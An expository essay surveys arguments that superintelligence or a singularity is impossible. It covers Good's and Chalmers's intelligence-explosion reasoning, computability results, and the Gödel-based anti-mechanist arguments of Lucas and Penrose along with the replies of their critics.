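# Can It Be Proved That Superintelligence or a Technological Singularity Is Impossible?

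## The claims at issue and what a proof would have to show

Superintelligence usually means an artificial system that far exceeds the best human minds. As philosophers mostly use the term, a technological singularity is a rapid climb to superintelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. This climb is also called an intelligence explosion. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book.

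Many people doubt that any of this will happen. A smaller group tries to prove that it cannot, usually by arguing from a theorem of logic, computer science or statistics to a limit on machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas did so in 1961 with Gödel's theorem, a result about what formal systems of mathematics can prove. More recently, the computer scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue on different grounds in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, is mathematically impossible.

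### Four different denials

Someone who declares that machines will never be smarter than people may mean any of these:

- Machines cannot think as humans do. Whatever they produce, no understanding or consciousness lies behind it.
- Machines cannot match human performance across the whole range of things people can do.
- Machines cannot exceed human performance.
- Machines cannot set off an intelligence explosion.

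The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued in the early 1980s that a computer could emulate a human brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour and still have no mind. Even if they are right, the mindless emulation could do a physicist's job, and an improved one could do it better than any physicist. The philosopher David Chalmers therefore sets their objection aside in *The Singularity* (2010) by stipulating that intelligence is measured purely by behaviour. Machines that produce superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

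Matching and exceeding human intelligence are also separate claims, though the distinction is less clear. A machine might fail at some ordinary human skill, such as open-ended conversation, yet beat everyone at mathematics and engineering. Computers have outplayed the best humans at chess for decades without being able to do most other things a chess player does. A machine that cannot match people at everything cannot exceed them if "exceed" means "exceed at everything", but it might if the word means "exceed at most things" or "exceed at the things that confer power". Machines might also match people and go no further. A perfect brain emulation would perform like the person whose brain it copies, so more accurate copying would not produce greater intelligence. The emulation might run a thousand times faster, but whether that counts as exceeding a human depends on whether speed is part of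 intelligence, and Chalmers assumes that it is not.

A smarter-than-human machine also doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. People might build one, find the next improvement harder than the last, and stall somewhat above the human level. Chalmers notes that a system well below human intelligence could, in principle, start an explosion if it were good at improving itself.

### I. J. Good's argument

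Most of the impossibility proofs would have to block an argument made by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) remarked that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In the famous version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and left the principles of later machines for the machines to devise.

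Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's definition supports the first step of his argument, but not his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose humans design the first ultraintelligent machine. It is then at most as good as the best machine humans can design. Since it surpasses humans at design, it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself, provided that anything better is possible. The second machine is more intelligent than the first, but for the process to continue it must also be a better designer. The definition doesn't guarantee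 this, because it compares machines only with humans. It also doesn't specify the size of each improvement, and many tiny improvements may not add up to much.

A related argument concerns speed alone. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set it out in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave a compact version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by its designers, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes them two years. They then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years.

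Read literally, the singularity is infinite growth in finite time, and Chalmers does not defend it. Relativity and quantum mechanics rule it out if they are correct, and so does a finite supply of energy. He defends a rise in intelligence towards whatever limits physics imposes, which he thinks are unlikely to be anywhere near the capacity of the human brain. A proof that nothing physical can grow to infinity would therefore not refute his position.

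### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated Good's reasoning so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs as follows, with the proviso "absent defeaters" attached to every line:

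1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows much more time than most singularity forecasts do (Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000). A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that "there will be a singularity unless something prevents it", which nobody could deny.

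Chalmers gives two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that people will eventually be able to emulate the brain, since it is a machine in the sense of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways, and that a good enough emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers gives the evolutionary argument less weight and relies mostly on emulation. Beings who ask how hard it is for intelligence to evolve necessarily live where it did evolve, so the evolutionary argument's evidence, their own existence, shows less about the difficulty than they might suppose.

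Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose all denied that a computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers answers that his premise does not require an ordinary computer. Penrose, for example, traces human thought to quantum processes that no algorithm captures. If brains exploit such processes, engineers might build something that exploits them too. Chalmers's reply leaves open whether anything resembling present-day computers would suffice, but it means that a theorem about computers alone cannot refute his premise.

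The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people first make AI. If they use an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, AI+ should follow quickly. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, though emulated researchers on fast hardware could help look for a method that is. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible.

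Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ fills in the gaps in Good's argument. AI₁ is the first machine smarter than any human, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers assumes that each AIₙ can create an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, so enough repetitions will exceed any given level of intelligence. This assumption rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument, and the obvious way it could fail is through diminishing returns.

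Some critics object that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity. Chalmers's argument does not require it to be one. He uses G to stand for any measurable capacity, such as programming skill, and assumes that humans can build a system with more G than they have, by some ratio r greater than 1. He also assumes that the ability to create systems with G rises at least in proportion to G. Each generation can then multiply G by r again. With r = 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent a generation, G grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The importance of this growth depends on what else increases with G. For example, an explosion in programming skill might improve science but not wisdom.

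Philosophers and scientists have contested each of these steps. In the *Introduction* to a journal issue of commentaries on Chalmers, Awret (2012) sorts the objections by premise. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denies that the brain is computational. The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubts that the methods are extendible. Igor Aleksander, another AI researcher, thinks designing a machine as good at design as its makers is much harder than Chalmers supposes.

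### Valid, sound, and the premise in between

Logicians separate two virtues of a deductive argument, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the standard definitions. An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Arguments about machines need one more notion, that of a bridge premise, which ties a term in a theorem to something in the world. All three appear in this example:

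- No fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2.
- The diagonal of this tabletop, in metres, is a number that multiplied by itself gives exactly 2.
- So no fraction gives the exact length of the diagonal.

The argument is valid, and its first line is a theorem known since antiquity. The line about the tabletop is the bridge premise. It would be true of a perfect square with sides of exactly one metre, but a real tabletop only comes close to that. So although the theorem is certain, the conclusion is only as secure as the claim about the tabletop. "A human mind is a formal system" and "human behaviour is a sample from a fixed probability distribution" are bridge premises of the same type.

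Chalmers's argument for a singularity is valid, apart from minor fixes to its time limits, so anyone who accepts its premises has to accept that there will be superintelligence, absent defeaters. This settles very little, because the premises are predictions that many informed people reject. Believers in a singularity are in the same logical position as those who claim to have proved it impossible, since both rely on deductions from premises that need defending.

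They do not carry the same burden of proof, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an argument can be flawed and its conclusion still true. If the brain turns out to be too complicated to emulate, one of Chalmers's supporting arguments fails, but superintelligence might still come from machine learning or from surgical and genetic improvements to human brains. A proof of impossibility has to rule out every such route, including those nobody has thought of yet.

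A proof also has to define its terms. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats "generally intelligent" as a relation rather than a simple property. A system is general relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, and a budget of resources. On that view, "AGI is impossible" and "AGI is inevitable" are both incomplete without those details. A proof could instead use a fixed standard, such as everything that some human can do, but it must then keep that standard from the theorem to the conclusion.

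### Kinds of "cannot"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences that use "cannot" or an equivalent in different senses. Four kinds of impossibility matter for machines.

A married bachelor is logically impossible, because the description contradicts itself. A fraction whose square is 2 is mathematically impossible, and no advance in engineering will produce one. Travel faster than light is physically impossible, because it would violate the laws of nature, though the idea involves no contradiction. A flight from London to New York in under an hour is practically impossible, because nobody has built a plane that fast, and this kind of impossibility may be permanent or may end as soon as next year.

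Perfect chess is mathematically possible but practically out of reach. A program for it is easy to describe, since it need only work through every possible continuation of the game. But the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) explains in *Will AI Succeed?* that the full tree would take more space and time than the universe contains. Machines still beat every human, because doing so does not require perfect play.

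Rapaport also holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is beyond computation, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. That seems right for his question of whether cognition is computable, but a law of physics might still rule out a machine that mathematics allows.

It matters which sense of "cannot" an argument of this kind supports. Landgrebe and Smith describe their thesis that no machine will ever achieve AGI as "modal and universal". They argue that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements needed to model a complex system such as the brain, but they do not claim that its workings would be uncomputable if anyone knew them. This looks more like a practical impossibility, which they believe to be permanent, than a mathematical one, such as the impossibility of a fraction whose square is 2.

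### What computers can and cannot compute

Most of the proofs borrow from the theory of computation, which began in the 1930s. Its central object is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of instructions. The mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single universal machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if it has that machine's instructions on its tape. A modern computer is a universal machine except that its memory is finite.

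These machines cannot compute most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs could be put in one numbered list. There are too many functions for any such list, even an infinite one.

The halting problem is the best-known specific case. The problem is to write a program that can determine, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, we could use it to write another program, D. D would take the text of a program and use H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If H's output was "stops", D would go into an endless loop, and if it was "runs for ever", D would stop. When given its own text, D would therefore do the opposite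 of whatever H's output said D would do. H would be wrong about D in either case, so no such H exists.

The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every program, but it allows programs that are right about nearly all the cases anyone meets. It also says nothing about people, so using it to distinguish humans from machines requires the bridge premise that humans can do what H cannot.

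Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each proposed that Turing machines can compute anything a person could work out by rote, with pencil, paper and unlimited patience but no insight. This claim, the Church–Turing thesis, is almost universally accepted but has no formal proof, because "by rote" is an informal idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that the logician Emil Post called it a "working hypothesis" and complained that Church had disguised it as a definition.

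The physical Church–Turing thesis is a much stronger claim. In the version the physicist David Deutsch published in 1985, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. It has to be a quantum computer, because a classical one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense. If he is right, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. But the thesis is a conjecture about nature, as Landgrebe and Smith point out. The survey *Fundamental Physics and Computation* also describes the opposite thesis, that some physical phenomena involve computing power beyond that of any Turing machine.

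Computationalism is a separate claim, that thinking is itself a form of computation. A computer might simulate a brain even if computationalism were false. Computers simulate rivers and planetary systems, and hardly anyone concludes from this that rivers compute. Computationalism also doesn't follow from the original Church–Turing thesis, which concerns rote calculation. The philosopher Jack Copeland named the mistake of thinking that it does the "Church–Turing fallacy". The mistake is easy to make. In the blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini describes finding a perfect example in an encyclopedia entry published under his own name.

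Some problems are computable but can take too long to solve. One example is finding the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible tours. With 20 there are about 60 million billion, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs nearly two years. With 30 it needs about 140 trillion years. Better methods are much faster, but the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all specialists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method. If they are right, no program can solve an NP-hard problem quickly and exactly in every case.

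NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Rapaport notes that Google Maps finds good enough routes for instances of the traveling salesperson problem every day. An argument that AI is intractable therefore has to show that human-level performance requires solving the hard cases or finding exact answers.

### Where the parties stand

Landgrebe and Smith believe that AGI can be proved impossible. The logician Selmer Bringsjord believes this too, but his argument is quite different. He argues that machines at the level of a Turing machine can never create anything above that level. Rapaport and Chalmers reply that the proofs fail, or hold only for someone who has already accepted a doubtful premise about minds. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises a similar objection to a theorem that learning human-like intelligence from examples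 is intractable.

Other sceptics argue from costs, growth rates and the historical record that a singularity is improbable, without claiming to prove it impossible. Chalmers counts three of the 26 commentaries on his paper as mildly sceptical, "without quite saying that it will not happen". In one of them, the philosopher Jesse Prinz expects a catastrophe to wipe out humanity before superintelligence arrives. This is logically compatible with Chalmers's argument, which treats a catastrophe as a "defeater", something that could prevent superintelligence.

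## Gödel's theorem and the claim that minds exceed machines

The best-known attempt to prove that machines cannot match people starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. The rules are so explicit that anyone can check a derivation without understanding it. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, has axioms such as x + 0 = x and the principle of mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and it is sound if everything it proves is true.

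### The incompleteness theorem

The logician Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, gives the theorem in its modern form. Let F be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could recognize. Then there is a sentence of arithmetic G(F), the Gödel sentence of F, such that:

- If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F).
- If F is ω-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G(F) either.

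A system is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that that number lacks it. This condition is slightly stronger than consistency. The logician Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove as long as it is consistent.

To build G(F), logicians first give every sentence and proof a code number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "y is the number of a proof of the sentence numbered x" is a relation between numbers that F can express, much like "y is a multiple of x". F can therefore express "the sentence numbered x has a proof in F".

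The proof also needs a way for a sentence to refer to itself. If a sentence contains a blank, we can fill the blank with the sentence's own code number, an operation we will call self-filling. For example, if "the number __ is even" has code number 52, self-filling gives "the number 52 is even". Self-filling amounts to a calculation on code numbers, so F can express it too.

If "self-filling the sentence numbered __ gives a sentence with no proof in F" is sentence number k, then self-filling it gives "self-filling the sentence numbered k gives a sentence with no proof in F". This new sentence is G(F). It is about the result of self-filling sentence number k, which is G(F) itself, so G(F) is true if and only if F does not prove it.

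Suppose F proved G(F). The proof would have a code number, and F could prove by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G(F). F would then prove that G(F) has a proof. It would also prove that G(F) has no proof, since that is what G(F) means, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

This reasoning is simple enough to formalize within F, so F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G(F), which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and much of the dispute about minds and machines depends on it.

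Krajewski (2020) explains in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that G(F) is equivalent to the statement that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solutions, so there is nothing mystical about its truth. Stronger systems can often prove statements that weaker ones cannot. Koellner (2018) describes a hierarchy of such systems in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on, but each system in the hierarchy has its own Gödel sentence.

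### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorem refutes mechanism, the view that the mind is a machine. The idea was not new, since Post had considered it by 1941 and Turing discussed it in 1950, but Lucas was the first to present it as a proof. The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine applies a finite number of definite rules to a finite number of starting assumptions. The sentences it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
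2. A machine equivalent to a human mind must be consistent and must produce the truths of simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, such a machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
4. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the machine is not equivalent to a human mind, and since this holds for any machine, no machine is.

The obvious response is to give the machine G(F) as an extra axiom. Lucas replies that this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A programmer could add a routine that generates Gödel sentences forever, but the resulting machine would still correspond to a formal system, so it would have a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a machine and Lucas then points to something it cannot do.

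Lucas claims only that minds and machines differ. He accepts that a machine might do better than people "in nearly all respects" and that the question it cannot answer is trivial. One failure is enough, because mechanism requires a single machine that can do everything a mind can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument, if it succeeded, would also refute "strong artificial intelligence", the thesis that a machine could in principle have all the cognitive abilities of a human.

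### Machines that guess and correct themselves

Krajewski considers the link between machines and formal systems the least controversial part of the argument. Neural networks, parallel processors and machine learning have made many more computations practical, but a Turing machine with enough time and memory could compute anything they can.

The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a way around Lucas's argument. A machine might adopt an unproved proposition, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop it if it led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that rules for adopting and dropping axioms are still rules, so Gödel's method applies to them too.

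That was too quick, because Gödel's theorem covers only systems whose theorems a machine could list one by one without ever taking any back. A machine that corrects itself may finally settle on opinions that can't be listed this way. For example, a machine could start by declaring every polynomial equation unsolvable in whole numbers, then try out numbers and withdraw a declaration whenever it finds a solution. It would never withdraw a correct declaration, and it would eventually withdraw every wrong one. Since every Gödel sentence amounts to the claim that some equation has no solution, this crude machine would end up affirming the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system. But nobody could ever tell which of its remaining declarations will stand.

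*Incompleteness for Stably Computable Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2022) extends both of Gödel's theorems to such machines. Suppose that the statements a machine permanently settles on include Peano arithmetic and satisfy a condition somewhat stronger than consistency. Then one can use the machine's program to construct a true sentence of arithmetic that those statements do not prove. Lucas could therefore extend his argument to self-correcting machines. But to see that the new sentence is true, a human would have to know that the statements that survive an endless series of revisions will meet this condition, which is much harder to claim than the consistency of a fixed list of axioms.

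### Fallible people and inconsistent machines

Turing answered the Gödelian argument by pointing out that people, like machines, get some questions wrong, and that catching one machine's error is a "petty triumph" over that machine alone. Lucas can fairly reply that the other machines don't matter, since he lets the mechanist choose which one to defend. Human error is a more serious difficulty for him. In ordinary logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its own Gödel sentence, so Gödel's theorem places no limit on it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings may be inconsistent machines.

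Lucas replies that our contradictions are more like malfunctions than a set policy, since we withdraw them when someone points them out. A truly inconsistent machine would affirm anything, whereas people are selective. He also rejects, as a model of the mind, a machine with a hidden contradiction and a rule that stops it from drawing the absurd consequences. Such a machine would accept a form of inference on one occasion and refuse it on the next merely to avoid those consequences.

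Krajewski agrees with Lucas that we are probably not hopelessly inconsistent, but he denies that anyone can be certain of it. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system of logic that turned out to contain a contradiction. When similar paradoxes appeared in set theory over a century ago, most of mathematics carried on as before. A contradiction can evidently remain in a body of reasoning for a long time without doing much damage. In *The Anti-Mechanist Argument Based on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Quinon (2020) summarizes Krajewski's criticism that the argument works only with the additional assumption that the human mind is consistent, which no one can formalize.

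Penrose, who revived the argument in 1989, answers the problem of error differently. Replying to nine critics, Penrose (1996) grants that individual mathematicians often go wrong. He is concerned with what they could establish in principle, and he thinks their errors can be corrected by a standard they can recognize. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. This is a good reason to trust mathematics, but his reply shifts the argument from people to an idealized mathematician who never makes a lasting mistake. The premise that no computer could produce what actual mathematicians produce then needs separate support.

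### Knowing that the machine is consistent

Putnam also attacked the claim that a human can see the truth of G(F). Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they know this about Peano arithmetic. But the F in Lucas's argument captures everything a human mathematician can do, and it may be as complicated as the brain. It is hard to see how anyone could verify that such a system is consistent.

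Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a talk he gave in 1990, argues that a mechanist who offers a machine as a model of the mind should be able to say whether it is consistent. An inconsistent machine is a bad model. If the mechanist says the machine is consistent, Lucas accepts this and concludes that G(F) is true. Lucas can instead ask whether the machine would affirm G(F). If it would, it is inconsistent. If it would not, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent machine affirms everything, and Lucas again concludes that G(F) is true.

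But Lucas now depends on outside information, the mechanist's word that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that a contradiction with Gödel's theorem would arise only if F reached G(F) from its own resources. A machine given the same information can derive G(F) immediately from the conditional it already proves. Lucas would say that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine. But a person who accepts the mechanist's word has also gained an extra premise, so the comparison shows no difference between minds and machines.

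The mechanist may also be unable to say whether a machine is consistent. Cheng proves that no algorithm can sort all machines into consistent and inconsistent ones. Lucas replies that we can still sometimes tell, and that mechanists who cannot should go away and do their homework. In an earlier exchange, he took up the philosopher Paul Benacerraf's suggestion that the mechanist might be the Prince of Darkness, who would presumably know whether the machine was consistent.

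Benacerraf concluded more modestly from Gödel's theorem that we might be machines without knowing which ones. Lucas objects that a mechanist who refuses to specify a machine and offers only a black box has said nothing of substance. This would be a fair complaint against someone who claimed to have built a model of the mind, but it doesn't refute the thesis that such a machine exists. We can know that something exists without being able to identify it, as when mathematicians prove that a large number has factors without finding any of them.

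Other critics pointed out that constructing G(F) from F is a mechanical procedure, so a machine can do it too. I. J. Good, the statistician who predicted an intelligence explosion, demanded a proof that Lucas could always make the next improvement, and argued that any such proof would serve as the design for a machine that could do the same. Lucas replied that he has "got the hang" of a style of argument that no single formalization fully captures.

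A result of Krajewski's makes this reply expensive. Suppose that Lucas's method is computable and that, for every consistent machine, it returns a sentence which that machine does not produce. Let A be the set of all the sentences the method returns. Cheng gives a short proof that A is inconsistent:

1. Because the method is computable, some machine M produces exactly the sentences in A.
2. If A were consistent, M would be a consistent machine, so the method would return a sentence for M that M does not produce.
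3. But that sentence would be in A, and M produces everything in A.
4. This is a contradiction, so A is inconsistent.

Anyone who tries to defeat every machine by a fixed method will therefore be committed to a contradiction. Lucas could avoid this by using the method only on consistent machines, but no algorithm can pick those out, so he would need the non-computable ability he set out to prove he has.

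Lucas took some comfort from the disagreement among his critics. Some suppose that we are consistent machines and don't know it, others that we are inconsistent machines. The two views are incompatible, but as Krajewski points out, any machine is either consistent or inconsistent, and Lucas's argument fails in both cases.

### Penrose's 1989 version

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose used essentially the same reasoning as Lucas, who had hoped to defend free will against a mechanical picture of the world. Penrose thinks human thought is a physical process, so he concluded that if no computer can reproduce it, some law of physics must be non-computable.

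Penrose states the logical part of the argument more carefully than Lucas did. He claims that human mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this because it follows from Gödel's theorem. If a sound system F captures our reasoning, we cannot use that reasoning to establish that F is sound. They disagree over whether we might be using a sound algorithm that we cannot know to be sound.

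Penrose admits it is logically possible that mathematicians follow a program they cannot fathom, but he finds this far-fetched, since mathematicians believe that they follow ideas they understand. He also doubts that natural selection could have produced such a program, because it would have to settle questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, and settling them made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is non-computational.

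The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks. If a general capacity for understanding can yield advanced mathematics as a by-product, a computable capacity might do so too, and we cannot tell from our ancestors' lives which kind they had. On the other point, Chalmers objects that Penrose imagines the program as a tidy list of axioms and rules, each of which a mathematician could inspect and approve. A simulation of a whole brain would look nothing like that. A theorem shows that any such program can be converted into axioms and rules, but these might be as complicated as the program itself. A mathematician can find every line of a published proof obvious without understanding the brain process that makes it obvious.

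### "I am F"

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose added an argument that nobody could answer by pointing out how complicated F is. Most of the early reviewers missed it. In it, "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof that is accessible to humans". The steps are:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an additional axiom. On the supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
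3. A sound system is consistent, so G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ does not prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from "I am F" by ordinary human reasoning. F′ contains all such reasoning and the axiom "I am F", so F′ does prove G(F′).
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Nobody has to inspect F here, because its soundness follows from the supposition and our confidence in our own methods. Chalmers says the argument avoids the obvious flaws of its predecessors. In his version the supposition is "I know that I am F", so the argument would rule out discovering that we are a particular machine. Penrose insists that "I am F" is enough, and that we therefore cannot be any system we could come to know, even if we never identified ourselves with it.

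Chalmers locates the error in the confidence that we are sound. Imagine a mathematician, human or artificial, who can do Peano arithmetic. She knows that she accepts the simple logical consequences of her beliefs, and that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. She is also certain that she believes no contradiction. The self-filling trick yields a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". She can now reason as follows:

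1. If I believed S, I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not, because that is what S means. So I would believe a contradiction.
2. I believe no contradiction, so I do not believe S.
3. But that is just S, so S is true.

Having concluded that S is true, she believes S and knows that she believes it, which contradicts her second conclusion. Certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a computer. Chalmers therefore concludes that we should give up that certainty, and that Penrose's contradiction has no bearing on computability.

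Penrose replies that his argument needs only what he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never halts. He imagines an oracle that affirms all true P-sentences and nothing else. This oracle can consistently trust itself because the troublesome sentence S is not a P-sentence, so the oracle never has to judge it. Self-trust therefore need not be contradictory if its scope is limited.

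The reply works against Chalmers's general claim, but it does not show that minds exceed machines, because Penrose's oracle is not a computer. For a computer, trust in its own P-sentences still leads to contradiction by Gödel's second theorem, since the statement that a formal system is consistent is itself a P-sentence. A mechanist can therefore accept everything Penrose says about the oracle and still conclude that human mathematicians are computable and lack the unassailable certainty he credits them with. Mathematicians may have excellent reasons to believe that their methods are sound, but the argument needs more than that, because the contradiction appears only if self-trust is one of the methods of proof that F captures.

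Logicians who tried to formalize the argument found a further problem. It applies the notions of truth and provability to sentences that contain those notions, which, without restrictions, leads to versions of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). The philosopher Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that Penrose seems to use an unrestricted notion of truth, in which case his premises are inconsistent whether or not minds are machines. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization. It describes a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy yields a sound argument, but judges that argument implausible because it relies on a pathological feature.

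### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself never claimed that his theorem refutes mechanism. In a 1951 lecture, he drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses every finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable for us, meaning that no proof humans could ever conceive would settle them. Both might be true. He ruled out only the possibility that a machine could equal the mind and the mind could also solve every mathematical problem.

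Let K be the set of all mathematical sentences that an idealized human mind could prove, and assume they are all true.

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly K. Then K is the set of theorems of a sound formal system.
2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence that this system does not prove. Humans cannot prove it either, since it is not in K.
3. Its negation is false, and K contains only truths, so humans cannot prove the negation.
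4. The sentence is therefore absolutely unsolvable for us. So either no machine produces exactly K, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems.

Lucas asserts that the mind surpasses every machine. Gödel's disjunction is weaker because it would hold if Lucas were right and might still hold if he were wrong. It is also better supported because the argument for it doesn't require anyone to recognize that the machine is consistent. If a machine equaled the mind, it would have a Gödel sentence that we could never prove.

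Koellner makes this precise in a formal theory with axioms for arithmetic, truth and absolute provability, meaning provability by an idealized human mind. The disjunction is a theorem of this theory, which supports Gödel's description of it as a "mathematically established fact". But results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Tim Carlson show that the axioms cannot prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Koellner's assumptions are generous to Lucas's side. For example, the idealized mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Since the axioms appear to cover everything Lucas and his allies assumed in their early arguments, those arguments cannot succeed without a further premise.

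The 1994 argument requires a richer theory, in which truth can apply to sentences about truth. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) constructs such a theory and proves the disjunction in it too.

The disjunction still relies on a bridge premise, that there is such a thing as the idealized human mind and that it proves only truths. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument but is sceptical of it. Actual mathematicians die, make mistakes and disagree, and it is not obvious that there is a fact about what they would prove if they had unlimited time and made no mistakes.

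Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. He did not think he had a proof, but he thought that solving the paradoxes about truth and similar concepts might yield one. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist and that people might even discover it empirically, but that they could never prove that it was equivalent or that it produced only correct theorems.

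### What would follow for superintelligence

If Lucas's argument worked, a computer would be unable to match one human ability, recognizing the truth of the computer's own Gödel sentence. Lucas expected machines to outdo people at much of arithmetic, so an AI system that proves a famous conjecture does not contradict him. His argument also gives no reason to think that a computer would be worse than people at physics, engineering, persuasion or the design of other computers. It would rule out a computer that matches people at everything, but not one that far exceeds them at most things. Bringsjord, who also places human minds above Turing machines, draws stronger conclusions.

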